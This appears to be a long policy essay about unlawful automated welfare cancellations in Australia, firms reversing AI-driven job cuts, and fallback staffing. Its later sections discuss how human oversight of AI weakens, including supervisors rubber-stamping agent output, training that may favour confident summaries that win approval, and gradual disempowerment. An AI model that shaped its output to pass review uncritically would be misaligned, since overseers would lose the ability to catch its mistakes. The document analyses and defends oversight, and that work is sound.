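DEWR believed the new wording only gave better legal support to what officers were already doing, so it planned no changes to the process. Its policy staff assumed its lawyers understood how the automated cancellations worked, while the lawyers assumed the policy staff understood what the new wording would require. The lawyers later said that the amendments "were therefore never designed to support automation of decisions".

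Services Australia nearly discovered the problem before the law existed. In April 2021 its staff asked DEWR for more detail about the removal of "must" and said it was "critically important" to meet. After they met, DEWR repeated that it expected no change in policy or process, and Services Australia raised no further concerns. The government introduced the bill a month later.

Routine checks missed the error because they assumed the automatic cancellations were lawful. DEWR tested whether the software followed its business rules, the department's own instructions for how the system should work. The Commonwealth Ombudsman could not establish that anyone had tested those rules against the law. Services Australia checked the quality of officers' decisions, but on the same assumption that the cancellations were lawful. Outside lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023, while advising DEWR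 on another matter.

DEWR then took almost ten months to pause the cancellations, on 4 July 2024. It had waited nearly six weeks before formally asking for legal advice, and received a draft of that advice in March. After the pause, another 45 people automatically lost their payments under a separate rule about reconnecting with employment services, which DEWR did not pause until September.

A staff shortage cannot explain this failure. The 964 cancellations averaged about 36 a month nationwide. If considering a person's circumstances had taken half a day, one full-time officer could have handled them all. Services Australia already had officers looking at each case, and none of the Ombudsman's five findings concerns a lack of staff.

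Officers needed training, but not because they had lost a skill, the usual explanation. They had never practised this discretion because the law had never given it to them before. The Ombudsman recommended annual training in administrative law, including how to exercise discretion, for everyone who makes these decisions. Training would have done little good while the only way to record an inadequate excuse also cancelled the payment. Adding a step to the software would not have been enough either, unless officers knew what to consider at that step.

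The age and complexity of the system made changes risky. In April 2020, DEWR's technical staff found an error that kept people in the Penalty Zone too long. A second error had a similar effect, and together they affected 1,165 people. DEWR did not release corrections until August and September 2023, and the corrections caused a third error, which led to 99 wrong penalties. The consulting firm Deloitte completed a review in June 2025. It found the system increasingly unstable and could give no assurance that the system's decisions were sound.

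A safeguard that might have exposed the problem was also missing. The 2022 law required DEWR's secretary to issue a framework to protect people who used digital employment services, covering fairness, transparency and freedom from bias. More than three years later, DEWR had drafted the framework but not issued it. After the Robodebt royal commission, DEWR had decided to wait for a government-wide approach to automated decisions, following a recommendation meant to prevent another Robodebt. The Ombudsman considered the delay unreasonable because DEWR could have issued its framework and amended it later.

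In March 2025, DEWR also paused the smaller penalties and cancellations for people who had lost or refused work. It began reviewing each unlawful cancellation and compensating the people affected, and it accepted all of the Ombudsman's recommendations (DEWR, *Secretary’s statement in response to the Ombudsman’s report*, 2025). The Ombudsman published a second report in December 2025, and DEWR accepted the recommendations that applied to it (DEWR, *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman’s report*, 2025).

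Reviewing 964 cases individually is practical, unlike reviewing 381,000 people's debts. DEWR has suspended the penalties to protect job seekers in future cases, much as the government stopped raising averaged debts in 2019. The Ombudsman advised DEWR not to resume cancellations for repeated failures until its policies, processes and systems all comply with the law. To meet that condition, somebody will have to separate the officer's finding about an excuse from the command that stops the payment.

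## Cuts that employers reversed quickly

Michigan and Australia needed years to repair the harm from their automated decisions. Other employers have reversed staffing cuts within weeks or months, and surveys published in 2026 suggest that many more have done so. If rehiring is that easy, the imaginary benefits office may risk less by dismissing its adjudicators.

### Companies that changed course

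Commonwealth Bank of Australia made the fastest of these reversals. In June 2025 it introduced a voice bot to answer customers' calls, and in late July it announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs as a result. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union said calls were increasing and the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones, and it took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal. On 21 August the bank withdrew the cuts and apologised, admitting it had not properly considered whether it still needed the jobs.

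The bank let the 45 employees choose whether to keep their jobs, move to other work in the bank or leave. Only about a month had passed since the announcement, so those who stayed had been away briefly, if at all, and needed no retraining. The mistake was also easy to spot, because people in the call centre could tell the phones were still busy.

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later, took longer to reverse its cuts and reversed less of them. In February 2024 it said that its AI chatbot was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. About 15 months later it began recruiting human agents again, and its chief executive acknowledged that it had gone too far in cutting costs with the chatbot, according to Bussewitz (2026), in *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts*. But Klarna kept the chatbot. A spokesperson said the company was directly hiring only a "small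 number" of highly skilled people and needed human agents for complex and sensitive cases, according to Hong (2026), in *‘AI rebounding’*. Klarna could seek new recruits rather than recall the agents it had stopped using because people usually learn customer service work in weeks or months.

Ford's case involves much more skilled work. The company had come to rely on automated quality checks, but their results disappointed it. In June 2026 it disclosed that it had hired, promoted or brought back about 350 veteran engineers over the previous three years, according to SmarterArticles' *Rehired by the Machine That Fired You* (2026). Many were former employees, and the group's job was to look for possible failures before parts reached the factory. Charles Poon, a vice president, said Ford had wrongly believed that giving AI the design requirements would be enough. The chief executive, Jim Farley,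 put the savings on warranty and recall costs at "hundreds and hundreds of millions" of dollars.

A Ford representative told Fortune that the engineers carried "the hard-earned wisdom of decades of design". Ford could not have trained beginners to that level in three years, so it found people who already had the experience. The 350 include engineers whom Ford promoted, so some had never left. None of these accounts connects the 350 to earlier dismissals, so Ford may have been adding expertise rather than undoing a cut. Ford also kept its AI tools and credits them with part of the improvement in quality.

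The technology company Syndio rehired one person faster than Klarna or Ford did. It dismissed Jonathan Vidales, a labour economist who had worked there for five years, in May 2026 and took him back in August. But in *We laid him off. Then we hired him back*, Syndio's chief executive, Colacurcio (2026), describes a reorganisation around AI, not software that had failed at his job. Several people resigned after the company gave them more responsibility and a quota, though she had expected to keep them, and Vidales applied for one of the newly opened roles.

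Of these companies, only Commonwealth Bank clearly restored the jobs it had meant to cut, and it did so before the cut had fully taken effect. None of them dismissed hundreds of people, ran without them for two years and then quickly rehired them.

### Federal employees recalled within months

US government agencies recalled larger numbers of people in 2025. In February the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, dismissed about 7,300 probationary employees, most of whom were new to their posts. In March federal courts ordered agencies to reinstate such employees. The IRS first put the dismissed employees on paid leave, then told them to return to work by 14 April.

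Those employees had been away for less than two months. Many were still in training when they left, so they had to resume it rather than recover old skills. Reinstating them also did not restore the IRS to its former size, because it was paying other employees to resign. The agency shrank from about 103,000 employees in January 2025 to 77,000 in May, according to the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration. By March, the dismissals and approved resignations already covered 31% of revenue agents, who audit taxpayers.

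In August 2025 the IRS allowed some employees who had accepted the resignation offer to stay. The offer had put them on paid leave until the end of September, so they could resume work before their employment ended. The General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings, had a similar advantage when it asked hundreds of employees to return that September. The Associated Press reported that they had been away for about seven months, much of that time on paid leave.

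The Social Security Administration, which pays pensions and disability benefits, announced in February 2025 that it would cut its staff from about 57,000 to 50,000. That summer it moved about 1,000 employees from local offices to its national telephone line, which left fewer people to serve the public in those offices.

The government cited poor performance when it dismissed probationary employees, and it wanted a smaller workforce in general. These agencies did not make the cuts because software had taken over the work. AI was presented more as a way to cope afterwards. In May 2025 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that better technology and AI would help keep tax collection strong, and the Social Security Administration was expanding its automated telephone service. The recalls are good evidence that an agency can quickly bring back people who are still on its payroll, but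 poor evidence about staff whose work a computer has been doing for years.

### What the rehiring surveys counted

The most widely reported survey comes from SHL, which sells tests for assessing job applicants and staff. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Rebounding* (2026), SHL commissioned an online survey of 1,029 employed adults in the United States and 1,007 in the United Kingdom in June and July 2026. In the US, 19.1% said that AI had replaced them and that the same employer had later asked them to return, compared with 13% in the UK.

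Hong's headline described this as nearly 20% of US workers replaced by AI, but the 19.1% is a share of everyone surveyed in the US. A rate of reversal would have to be a share of the people AI had replaced, including those who never heard from their employer again. The survey left out some of those people because it covered only adults with jobs. It also counted invitations to return rather than people who went back.

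The 19.1% figure is hard to believe even as a share of all workers. About 160 million people have jobs in the United States, so 19.1% would be roughly 30 million. From January 2025 to October 2026, employers attributed about 176,000 announced job cuts to AI, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas figures cited by Hong. That count misses small employers and unannounced cuts, but these are unlikely to explain why the first number is more than 170 times the second. Some respondents may have counted a change of duties as being replaced, or blamed AI for layoffs that had other causes.

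The staffing firm Robert Half surveyed more than 2,000 US hiring managers in April 2026, according to its *Two-thirds of U.S. employers plan to increase hiring in second half* (2026). Three in ten employers eliminated positions after adopting AI and later added them back, according to Robert Half's *The AI hiring paradox*. TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* (2026) gives the figure as about 29% of surveyed companies, with the highest rate, 44%, in finance.

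Hong also cites a July figure from the same firm. Among hiring managers whose organisations had cut positions because of AI, 32% later had to reinstate the same or similar roles. The earlier 29% probably also refers only to employers that had made cuts. If it referred to all employers, and 32% of those that made cuts later restored positions, then about nine in ten employers must have cut positions because of AI, which is implausible.

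Employers can restore a role for reasons other than the AI failing. Of the managers behind the 32% figure, 39% cited increased business demand. A related Robert Half survey of 1,365 hiring managers in Canada found that 34% of employers that cut jobs while first adopting AI had reinstated them or very similar ones, according to HCAMag's *How can employers gain trust of workers rehired after AI layoffs?*. The most common reasons, at 38% each, were increased demand and an unexpected need for human oversight, according to HR Reporter's *'AI correction hires' on the rise as Canadian employers reverse course*. Almost as many, 37%, said that their teams had not fully or consistently adopted the AI tools.

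Surveys of employers also cannot show how many jobs came back. Suppose 100 companies each cut 50 jobs, and 30 of them later restore one job each. A survey would count 30% of employers as having reversed their cuts, although only 30 of the 5,000 jobs, or 0.6%, had returned.

The research firm Gartner surveyed 275 leaders of customer service departments. *AI's effect on customer service headcount* (Gibson, 2026) reports that 21% had cut agents because of AI, by an average of 16.7% over 18 months. Seven percent had rehired people after earlier reductions, and 11% planned to. If those earlier reductions were all because of AI, about a third of the departments that cut agents because of AI had rehired somebody, but some departments may have made them for other reasons.

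Careerminds, a company that helps employers handle layoffs, ran the survey that comes closest to counting restored jobs. In February 2026, it questioned 600 human resources professionals who had made layoffs in the previous 12 months. *Businesses rush to rehire staff after regretted AI driven cuts* (Tilo, 2026) reports that among organisations with AI-led layoffs, 32.7% had rehired for between a quarter and half of the roles and 35.6% for more than half. Counting every organisation equally, the average share of roles restored would be between 26% and 60%. This average gives a company that cut three jobs the same weight as one that cut 3,000, so it is not the share of all jobs restored.

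About 52% said they had rehired within six months. The timing of the survey makes rehiring look quick, because the survey could record only rehiring that happened within a year of the layoffs. An employer that needed three years to rebuild its staff would be counted as not having done so yet.

Company records suggest that laid-off workers seldom return to their old employers. Visier, which sells workforce software, analysed data on 2.4 million employees at 142 companies and found that employers rehired about 5.3% of the people they had laid off, according to Axios' *"Boomerang" hires suggest AI layoffs aren't sticking* (2025). That figure covers layoffs for any reason, so the rate after AI-related cuts could be higher. The share of roles that employers restore could also be much higher than the rehiring rate, since they can fill those roles with new people.

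### Forecasts and the firms behind them

In *Predictions 2026*, Forrester predicts that employers will quietly reverse half of all layoffs attributed to AI. This figure is a forecast, although news reports often mention it alongside survey results. Forrester also says that 55% of employers regret laying people off for AI, according to Stan (2026) in *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced*, but employers who regret a layoff may not reverse it.

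Forrester expects employers to refill the jobs offshore or at lower wages. Gartner (2026) forecasts that by 2029 employers will rehire 30% of the people replaced by AI, often at a higher cost. Both forecasts could be right if employers send routine work abroad and pay more to rehire a few experts. But only rehiring the experts would bring back the skills they had lost.

All these firms can benefit from reports that employers regret cuts. Robert Half earns fees when employers hire through it. SHL can offer its tests to employers who fear dismissing the wrong people, Gartner and Forrester sell advice to managers deciding what to do about AI, and Careerminds helps employers handle layoffs. These interests give the firms a reason to ask questions that produce a large number of regretful employers, though that doesn't make the figures false. Employers, however, have a reason to play down reversals.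 Lucy Beaumont, a senior vice president at SHL, told Bussewitz that companies whose shareholders had welcomed a cut may reverse it quietly, so public announcements probably miss some reversals.

Many of the cuts may also have been easy to reverse because AI had never taken over the work. Gartner (2026) attributes only 1% of layoffs in the first half of 2025 to AI making employees more productive. Kathy Ross, a Gartner analyst interviewed by Gibson, describes employers that cut staff expecting AI to do the work, then found that it could not. In such cases the remaining staff stay in practice because they still do the work themselves.

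### What people wanted before they would return

In SHL's survey, 51% of the workers asked back wanted a substantial pay rise, 42% wanted written guarantees of job security and 40% wanted to know how their employer would use AI in their role. Among the Americans, 30% wanted an apology or acknowledgement from the company's leaders. Only 8% said they would not return under any circumstances. Beaumont was less hopeful, telling Bussewitz that many people do not want to go back to a company that laid them off.

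A private employer can agree to most of these terms as soon as its managers decide to. A public agency usually has fixed pay scales, and it can't offer long guarantees if its funding is temporary. Brooks Holtom, a management professor, advised returning workers to ask for a renewable one-year contract that pays them if the employer ends it early. An agency with temporary funding could offer that, but it might not persuade an experienced adjudicator to leave a permanent job.

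### When reversal is easy

Five conditions helped the employers that reversed their cuts quickly, though no employer needed all of them. The job took little time to learn, the former workers had left recently, the employer could still reach them, it controlled the money to pay them, and no law set a standard that each of their decisions had to meet. A public agency can meet these conditions for one job but not for another.

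| Condition | Benefits helpline staff | Benefits adjudicators |
|---|---|---|
| Training is short | Yes, weeks or months | No, two years in the earlier example |
| People left recently | Often, because callers notice long waits at once | Seldom, because wrong refusals can stay hidden for years |
| Former staff are available | Less important, because new recruits learn quickly | Only 50 of 400 after two years in the earlier example |
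| The employer controls the budget | No | No |
| No legal standard applies to each decision | Mostly, because staff give information and update records | No |

The length of training seems to matter more than control of the budget. HMRC, the UK tax authority, did not control its own budget either, but its telephone service recovered within months of recruiting 2,400 people in 2015. If those recruits had needed two years of training, the same spending would have barely improved the service that winter.

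Ford avoided long training by finding experienced people, which would be harder for a benefits office. An engineer who has spent years designing parts for one carmaker can use much of that knowledge at another, but few people outside the benefits office have decided claims under its law. The office might recruit lawyers or adjudicators from other agencies, who know how to weigh evidence, but they would still have to learn the rules on who qualifies.

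If Klarna is short of experienced agents, it can also let new ones refund any customer with a plausible complaint and accept the loss. An adjudicator cannot approve a claim just to shorten the queue, because the law sets out who qualifies, and the claimant can appeal against a refusal. An agency could ask for the power to pay first and check later. This would protect people with no other income, but the agency would also pay some people who did not qualify, and would later need adjudicators to decide who had to repay the money.

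Laws that protect employees, rather than govern the decisions they make at work, can also speed up a reversal. Commonwealth Bank withdrew its cuts during a dispute before a workplace tribunal, and the IRS recalled its probationary employees after court orders. In both cases, the employees or their union could challenge the cut as soon as they learned of it. Benefit claimants can't object this early because they learn about a faulty system only after it has decided their cases.

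An agency can create two of the missing conditions by delaying the departures. In Gartner's survey, 39% of customer service leaders were moving agents to other parts of the business, where the employer could still reach them. If the benefits office kept its 400 adjudicators in other jobs for six months after the software took over, it would delay $18 million of its planned savings but get some useful work in return. The delay would help only if the office discovered the software's mistakes in that time, which it could do by having some of the 400 re-decide a random sample of the claims by hand.

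## Whether the argument holds for more capable AI

MiDAS and Robodebt spread people's wages evenly over weeks they had not worked and used the result as proof of overpayment. Current AI can read a whole claim file, detect that a payslip contradicts the average, and draft a letter to the employer requesting dates. The older systems may therefore be a poor guide to what happens when an office replaces staff with AI that can do much of an adjudicator's job.

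### The case that there is less to reverse

If the imaginary benefits office had replaced its 400 adjudicators with more capable AI that made fewer mistakes than they did, a court would have less reason to order the office to stop using it. If the AI broke down, the office could move its claims to a second AI system within hours instead of spending eight years rebuilding its staff. If the law still required human decisions, AI could tutor the recruits, check their practice cases and update the old manual. A reserve of trained adjudicators would then be a waste of money.

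This objection grows stronger as AI improves. The tasks that AI can reliably complete alone have been doubling in length about every four months, according to figures from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, cited in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

Better AI would not have prevented everything that went wrong in Michigan and Australia. Michigan's investigators could read case files, but they reached the same wrong answers as MiDAS when they followed its rule about averaged wages. Australian officials kept averaging income after colleagues told them it was inconsistent with the law. A capable AI system might have raised the same doubts, but officials could have ignored it too.

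### How a better checker can weaken the people behind it

Gan and Gan compare three organisations with different automated checkers. Each organisation pays for the amount of practice and training that minimises its total costs, including the harm from errors it misses. The organisation with the best checker has the staff least able to take over.

| | Weakest checker | Middling checker | Best checker |
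|---|---|---|---|
| Routine work kept for practice | 100% | 31% | 0% |
| Errors caught while the checker works | 86.8% | 91.1% | 99.3% |
| Errors caught when it first fails | 75.0% | 50.0% | 21.5% |
| One period later | 75.6% | 56.7% | 36.2% |
| Five periods later | 77.1% | 69.7% | 62.6% |
| Ten periods later | 77.8% | 74.6% | 71.5% |

People with no training in the task would catch 12.6% of errors. When the best checker first fails, the staff behind it catch only slightly more.

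The model adds up the evidence from the staff's skill (*K*), the checker (*G*) and what an untrained person could see (0.25). With false alarms held at 5%, the chance of catching an error is Φ(√(0.25 + *K* + *G*) − 1.645), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. With the best checker, *G* is 16 and *K* is 0.48, so the chance is 99.3%. Removing that checker reduces *G* to 0 and the chance to 21.5%.

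Adding one unit of skill to those 0.48 would raise detection from 53% to 64% if the organisation had the weakest checker, which contributes 2.25, and from 99.3% to 99.5% if it had the best. The extra skill would be very useful during a failure, raising detection from 21.5% to 37%, but the organisation has to pay for it in every ordinary period too. The managers in the model foresee the loss of skill and bear all the harm from errors, and they still decide that practice isn't worth the cost.

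Better AI does lower the total cost. When the three organisations start with the same skill, their costs per period are 1.835, 1.203 and 0.701 in the model's units, from the weakest checker to the best. Guaranteeing that staff could catch at least half of all errors whenever the checker failed would cost the first two nothing extra, because they already keep enough skill. It would cost the third another 0.106, or about 15%, bringing its total to 0.807, which is still less than half of what the organisation with the weakest checker pays. An organisation that buys better AI can therefore afford a reserve of skill out of the savings, though it has no financial reason of its own to keep one.

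The 15% buys a modest guarantee. Catching 90% of errors without the checker would take about 3.4 times as much skill as catching half.

These results depend on several assumptions:

- Staff must add something even while the checker works. If AI became so good that people added nothing, further improvement would not by itself reduce the value of their skill, which would already lie entirely in covering failures.
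- Every checker is down a fifth of the time, however good it is. On the model's figures, it works for about 33 periods on average and then fails for about eight. Better AI may fail less often, which would reduce the harm but also the reason to keep practising.
- Everyone notices the failure at once. If the checker quietly got worse, nobody would start rebuilding.
- New training takes effect in the next period. This makes the recovery within ten periods look fast for any job that, like adjudication in the earlier example, takes years to learn.

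Gan and Gan chose the numbers for illustration and did not estimate them from a real organisation. They also note that the fall in detection among Polish colonoscopists does not establish the mechanism they propose.

### How much fallback skill a firm would choose to keep

*Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) separates two kinds of AI progress that Gan and Gan's comparison does not. Capability is how good the AI's work is when it functions, and reliability is how often it functions. In the paper's model, a firm decides how much to involve a worker in each task, though the worker is less productive than the AI. Involving the worker lowers current output but preserves the worker's skill for times when the AI isn't working.

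If a firm's workers cannot leave, greater future AI capability does not affect this choice, because the workers' skill matters only when the AI is off. But greater reliability leads the firm to spend less on keeping its workers ready, because it expects to need them less often.

More reliable AI also makes it harder for workers to keep their skills. In the model, people learn partly by handling failures, so when failures are rare they need to do more of the ordinary work. In an example from Singh and colleagues, a worker must take part in 63% of the work to avoid losing skill if the AI fails 35% of the time, and in 92% if it fails 5% of the time. These percentages depend on the assumed rates of learning and forgetting.

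The firm aims for a worker who is just good enough to take over, so it spends most on the least skilled workers and lets the skills of the best decline. In the last period, it has no future to prepare for, so it stops involving anyone less productive than the AI. A director who expects to leave the benefits office in two years has a similar incentive.

Competition for workers can change the pattern. People like jobs that build skills they can use elsewhere, so firms may keep their better workers involved to attract them. This would probably help a software company more than a benefits office, because few other employers need someone who knows how to decide claims under one country's benefit law.

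### AI as a backup and as a teacher

A second AI system, like any backup software, can take over when the first breaks down, but it is poor protection against a mistake that both systems share. If both learned benefit law from the same faulty guidance, they could wrongly refuse thousands of the same claims, and their agreement would make the refusals look correct.

In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) accept that one machine should sometimes supervise another, but argue that people can respond to features of a situation that no rule captures. They argue that engineers would already have built this ability into machines if anyone could codify it. The argument is weak when applied to modern AI, which learns from examples and does many things nobody has written down as rules. A legal requirement that humans make the decisions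 may be a stronger reason to keep staff.

More capable AI may do more to shorten training. If it took over part of the supervision of recruits' casework, some of the 75 supervisors might return to deciding claims. If it also cut training from two years to one, the office would recover in six years instead of eight.

How well people learn with AI depends heavily on how they use it. Singh and colleagues cite an experiment in which high-school students with an unrestricted AI tutor solved more problems while they had it, but after losing it scored below classmates who had never used it. They also cite a study in which programmers who used AI to learn a new code library gained little speed on average and ended up worse at reading and debugging code by themselves. An office could reduce this danger by making recruits decide each practice claim before they see the AI's answer. It would also need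 old claims with known outcomes, because if the AI misreads the law, recruits will learn the misreading.

### When a reserve pays for itself

Suppose a reserve costs the benefits office $5 million a year, and a failure costs $200 million more without the reserve than with it. The reserve is then worth its cost only if the risk of failure is above 2.5% a year. At a risk of 4%, going without the reserve adds an average of $8 million a year in losses. If better AI halves that risk to 2%, the average added loss falls to $4 million, which is less than the reserve costs.

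A failure does just as much harm when the yearly risk is 2% as when it is 4%. Over 20 years, an office with a 2% yearly risk has about a one-in-three chance of at least one failure. The office could make the right decision based on these figures and still leave claimants waiting for years.

The office is also unlikely to know which figure is correct. It would probably go ten years without a failure either way, with a probability of 82% at a 2% annual risk and 66% at a 4% annual risk. Gan and Gan point out that a guaranteed minimum level of detection has an advantage here, because nobody has to estimate the chance of a rare failure to set it.

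Better AI may also raise the cost of a failure, because the office will trust it with more work. If the extra loss grew from $200 million to $300 million, the reserve would again be worth its cost, even at 2%.

### The value of being able to change course

These sums treat the cut as a single choice, but the office may learn more about the risk later. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value". *Metis AI* (2026), a paper on tasks that resist automation, credits Arrow and Fisher (1974) with showing that the ability to act differently later has value when the consequences of an irreversible decision are uncertain. Dixit and Pindyck (1994) compared such a decision to using up a financial option.

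Suppose the office thinks the yearly risk is equally likely to be 0.5% or 3.5%. The average is 2%, and at that risk the reserve is not worth its cost. But if the office waits a year and has adjudicators re-decide a sample of claims, it will find out which figure is right. It can then cut the reserve only if the risk is 0.5%.

| Decision | Expected cost over ten years |
|---|---|
| Keep the reserve throughout | $50 million |
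| Cut it now, with no way back | $40 million |
| Keep it for a year, then decide | $32 million |
| Cut it now, and rebuild at once for free if the risk is high | $31 million |

Waiting costs $5 million in the first year. After that, the office either goes without the reserve and loses an average of $1 million a year, or keeps it for $5 million a year. The average of the two is $3 million a year, or $27 million over nine years, which brings the total to $32 million. If the office could rebuild its reserve instantly, it should cut now. Because it can't, waiting saves it $8 million. The harder a cut is to reverse, the more an office should pay to learn about the system first.

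The example assumes that a year's sample is enough to answer the question. In practice, re-deciding claims would reveal everyday mistakes much better than it would predict a court ruling or a supplier's collapse.

*Who Can Change Course?* (2026), a review of how institutions keep control over the AI they use, argues that evidence of a problem has to reach someone with the authority to alter the contract or stop the system. Staff in Michigan and Australia saw the errors but could not stop the systems. A reserve of adjudicators would have the same weakness if managers could ignore its findings.

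### When many agencies rely on one model

The office could also share reserve staff with other agencies. Suppose 50 agencies like it each have a 2% chance of a system failure each year. If the failures are independent, about one agency will have a failure in an average year, and the other 49 can lend it staff, much as Canadian departments lent pay advisers. The agencies could share five reserve teams for $25 million a year, or $500,000 per agency. Five teams would be too few only about once in 2,000 years, provided each failure ended within the year.

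If all 50 agencies use the same model, one fault can stop them all. The agencies still average one failure a year between them, but all 50 fail at once, about once every 50 years. No agency then has staff to lend, and all compete for the same retired adjudicators. If this raised each agency's extra loss to $400 million, the expected loss at a 2% risk would be $8 million a year, so each agency should pay $5 million for its own reserve.

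*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) applies the same idea to humanity, which it describes as resilient because its many parts fail in different ways. Sharing a model also has benefits, since fifty agencies will probably find a fault sooner than one would, and the supplier can correct it for all of them at once.

### Code written by AI

AI companies now use AI to write much of their own code. Anthropic disclosed in a securities filing that its Claude models wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026. *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界, reports that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. Singh and colleagues note that AI generates about three-quarters of Google's new code, up from about half in late 2025, and that engineers approve it.

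Anthropic delegates more than coding to AI. Huamani (2026) reports in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development in August, under human supervision, and that the company had about 30,000 AI agents working on research and engineering.

AI can take over most of a task without a staffing cut. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that a company where Claude writes 90% of the code usually needs "just as many software engineers", who edit, supervise or write the hardest parts, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says AI now writes over 90% of the code behind Claude*. Such a company would have no posts to refill because it kept its engineers.

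But keeping the engineers does not preserve a company's old capacity to work without AI. If Claude were unavailable and every engineer went back to the 2024 pace, Anthropic would produce about 2% as much code a day as it does now. Code volume is a crude measure, and a company could postpone new features. It would still have to repair services that customers are using, though, and some engineers may be out of practice at coding by hand. In January, Boris Cherny, who heads Anthropic's Claude Code tool, said he had not made even small edits by hand for more than two months (Fortune, 2026).

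### What supervising agents does to the supervisors

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces plans, explanations and actions faster than a person can read them. The person approves requests by habit, and also does less of the underlying work and gradually becomes worse at judging it.

More capable AI systems add a danger that the older benefit systems did not pose. Developers often use people's approvals to train and evaluate AI. If tired supervisors approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favour confident summaries and simplified plans, which are even easier to approve without thought. Poor review would then miss the AI's mistakes and also make it worse.

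Mitchell and colleagues propose that reviewers record their own decision before they see the agent's, do some tasks without AI, and rotate between jobs. They also suggest that employers plant known errors in the agent's output. If the benefits office planted 50 errors each month and its adjudicators caught 40 in January but only 25 in June, it would know that human review was failing while the AI still worked. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such tests could turn into workplace surveillance.

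The paper also answers three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. The paper responds that an agent takes actions that somebody has to authorise, whereas a search engine returns something to read. The second is that better explanations and records would help. The paper accepts this but questions whether they can cure fatigue or replace lost expertise. The third is that AI will soon serve people's aims so dependably that supervision becomes unnecessary. The paper responds that nobody has demonstrated this and that current rules require supervision anyway.

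The last reply is the least secure because it depends on what AI can do now. Much of the evidence for the decline in supervisors also comes from short studies and workers' own reports, not from following the same people over years. Planting errors, as proposed, would be useful partly because it would supply that missing evidence.

### Which of the five reasons grow stronger

The argument that staffing cuts are hard to reverse assumes that AI systems sometimes fail or that organisations sometimes withdraw them. More capable AI weakens this assumption by making fewer ordinary mistakes. It does much less to prevent a court ruling, a supplier's bankruptcy or a sudden price rise, any of which can lead an organisation to stop using a system that works well.

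The premise that people must then take over also becomes weaker where a second AI system can do the work, unless the law requires a human decision or both systems share a fault.

The other two premises, that the cut removed something people need and that rebuilding is too slow, depend on the five mechanisms. More capable AI does not change all five in the same direction.

| Mechanism | What strengthens it | What weakens it | Likely result |
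|---|---|---|---|
| Skill atrophy | People practise less | Exercises without AI, if the employer pays for them | Stronger |
| Lapsed manual fallback | AI handles volumes that people cannot match | AI can update manuals and explain old records | Stronger for volume, weaker for paperwork |
| Vendor dependence | Few companies can build the best models | AI can rewrite code and convert records | Depends on the contract |
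| Budget baseline | Deeper cuts make restoration a larger request | AI's ability makes little difference | Stronger |
| Training lag | Fewer people train for work they expect AI to do | AI can help to teach recruits | Weaker at first, then possibly stronger |

The budget problem grows quickly with the size of the cut. If AI allowed the office to keep only 100 adjudicators, they would cost $9 million a year. Restoring all 1,000 would then mean asking for another $81 million, or nine times the existing budget. The office in the original example had to ask for two-thirds more.

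More capable AI could reduce or increase an agency's dependence on vendors. Michigan waited more than a year for a change to MiDAS. AI might now help the agency's own programmers write such a change, if the agency had the right to alter the code. But an agency that rents a model from one of a few companies cannot rewrite that model.

The training lag depends on whether anyone is still entering the profession. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes "anticipatory disinvestment", in which people and firms stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace. This could begin before the AI works. An AI tutor would shorten each recruit's training but would not help an office with no experienced adjudicators left to confirm that the recruits were ready.

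### Whether a society could lose the ability to reverse course

An office that has lost its adjudicators may be able to borrow some from an office that kept them, but not if every office has handed the same work over to AI. Kulveit and colleagues argue more broadly that people could gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and government even if no AI system ever tried to seize power.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments and companies serve people partly because they depend on people's work, as well as their votes and spending. Labour earns about 60% of US national income. If AI did most of the work, people would lose wages and bargaining power, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies that kept close human oversight would lose business to those that did not. Companies could then use their growing wealth to influence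 laws and public opinion, which would speed up the change. Kulveit and colleagues call the possible result "effectively irreversible".

A government can rebuild a benefits office if it is willing to pay and wait, but in Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, the people who want to reverse course no longer have the power to insist on it.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of critical notes that its author calls very rough, argues that this scenario is convincing only if AI does not reliably serve its owners' aims, or if power ends up with a small number of people rather than leaving human hands. People would still own the companies, and governments could tax AI's earnings. It also argues that letting AI make decisions could be good for people if the AI serves their interests, and that society can respond to gradual problems as they appear.

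In *Also very rough response*, a discussion of the notes, Kulveit and colleagues' side replies that property is only as secure as the state that protects it. Someone who loses their savings today can still earn a wage, but that may not be possible once AI is more capable. The discussion also points out that people can keep formal power after losing real power, as British kings did. HMRC still collects revenue in the King's name. Another participant objects that kings lost their power through wars and revolutions, not by letting it slip away unnoticed.

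Employers' experience partly supports both sides on whether society can respond in time. Commonwealth Bank withdrew its cuts within a month because staff could see that the phones were still busy. The Finnish accountants noticed nothing until their software was gone, and Australia took almost five years to act on its first internal legal warning. Gradual change leaves time to respond only if somebody is measuring the harm and has the power to act.

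In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing only the forces that speed the process up. People organise, protest and fight over new technology, so its course may branch or reverse. Michigan's claimants sued, and legal action contributed to about a third of the cancellations that Redden and colleagues found. But Jedlička also counts lock-in among the forces, and *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) models one form of it, in which each user of AI benefits when others use it too. People may therefore keep delegating after errors have begun to spread and fewer users can recognise them.

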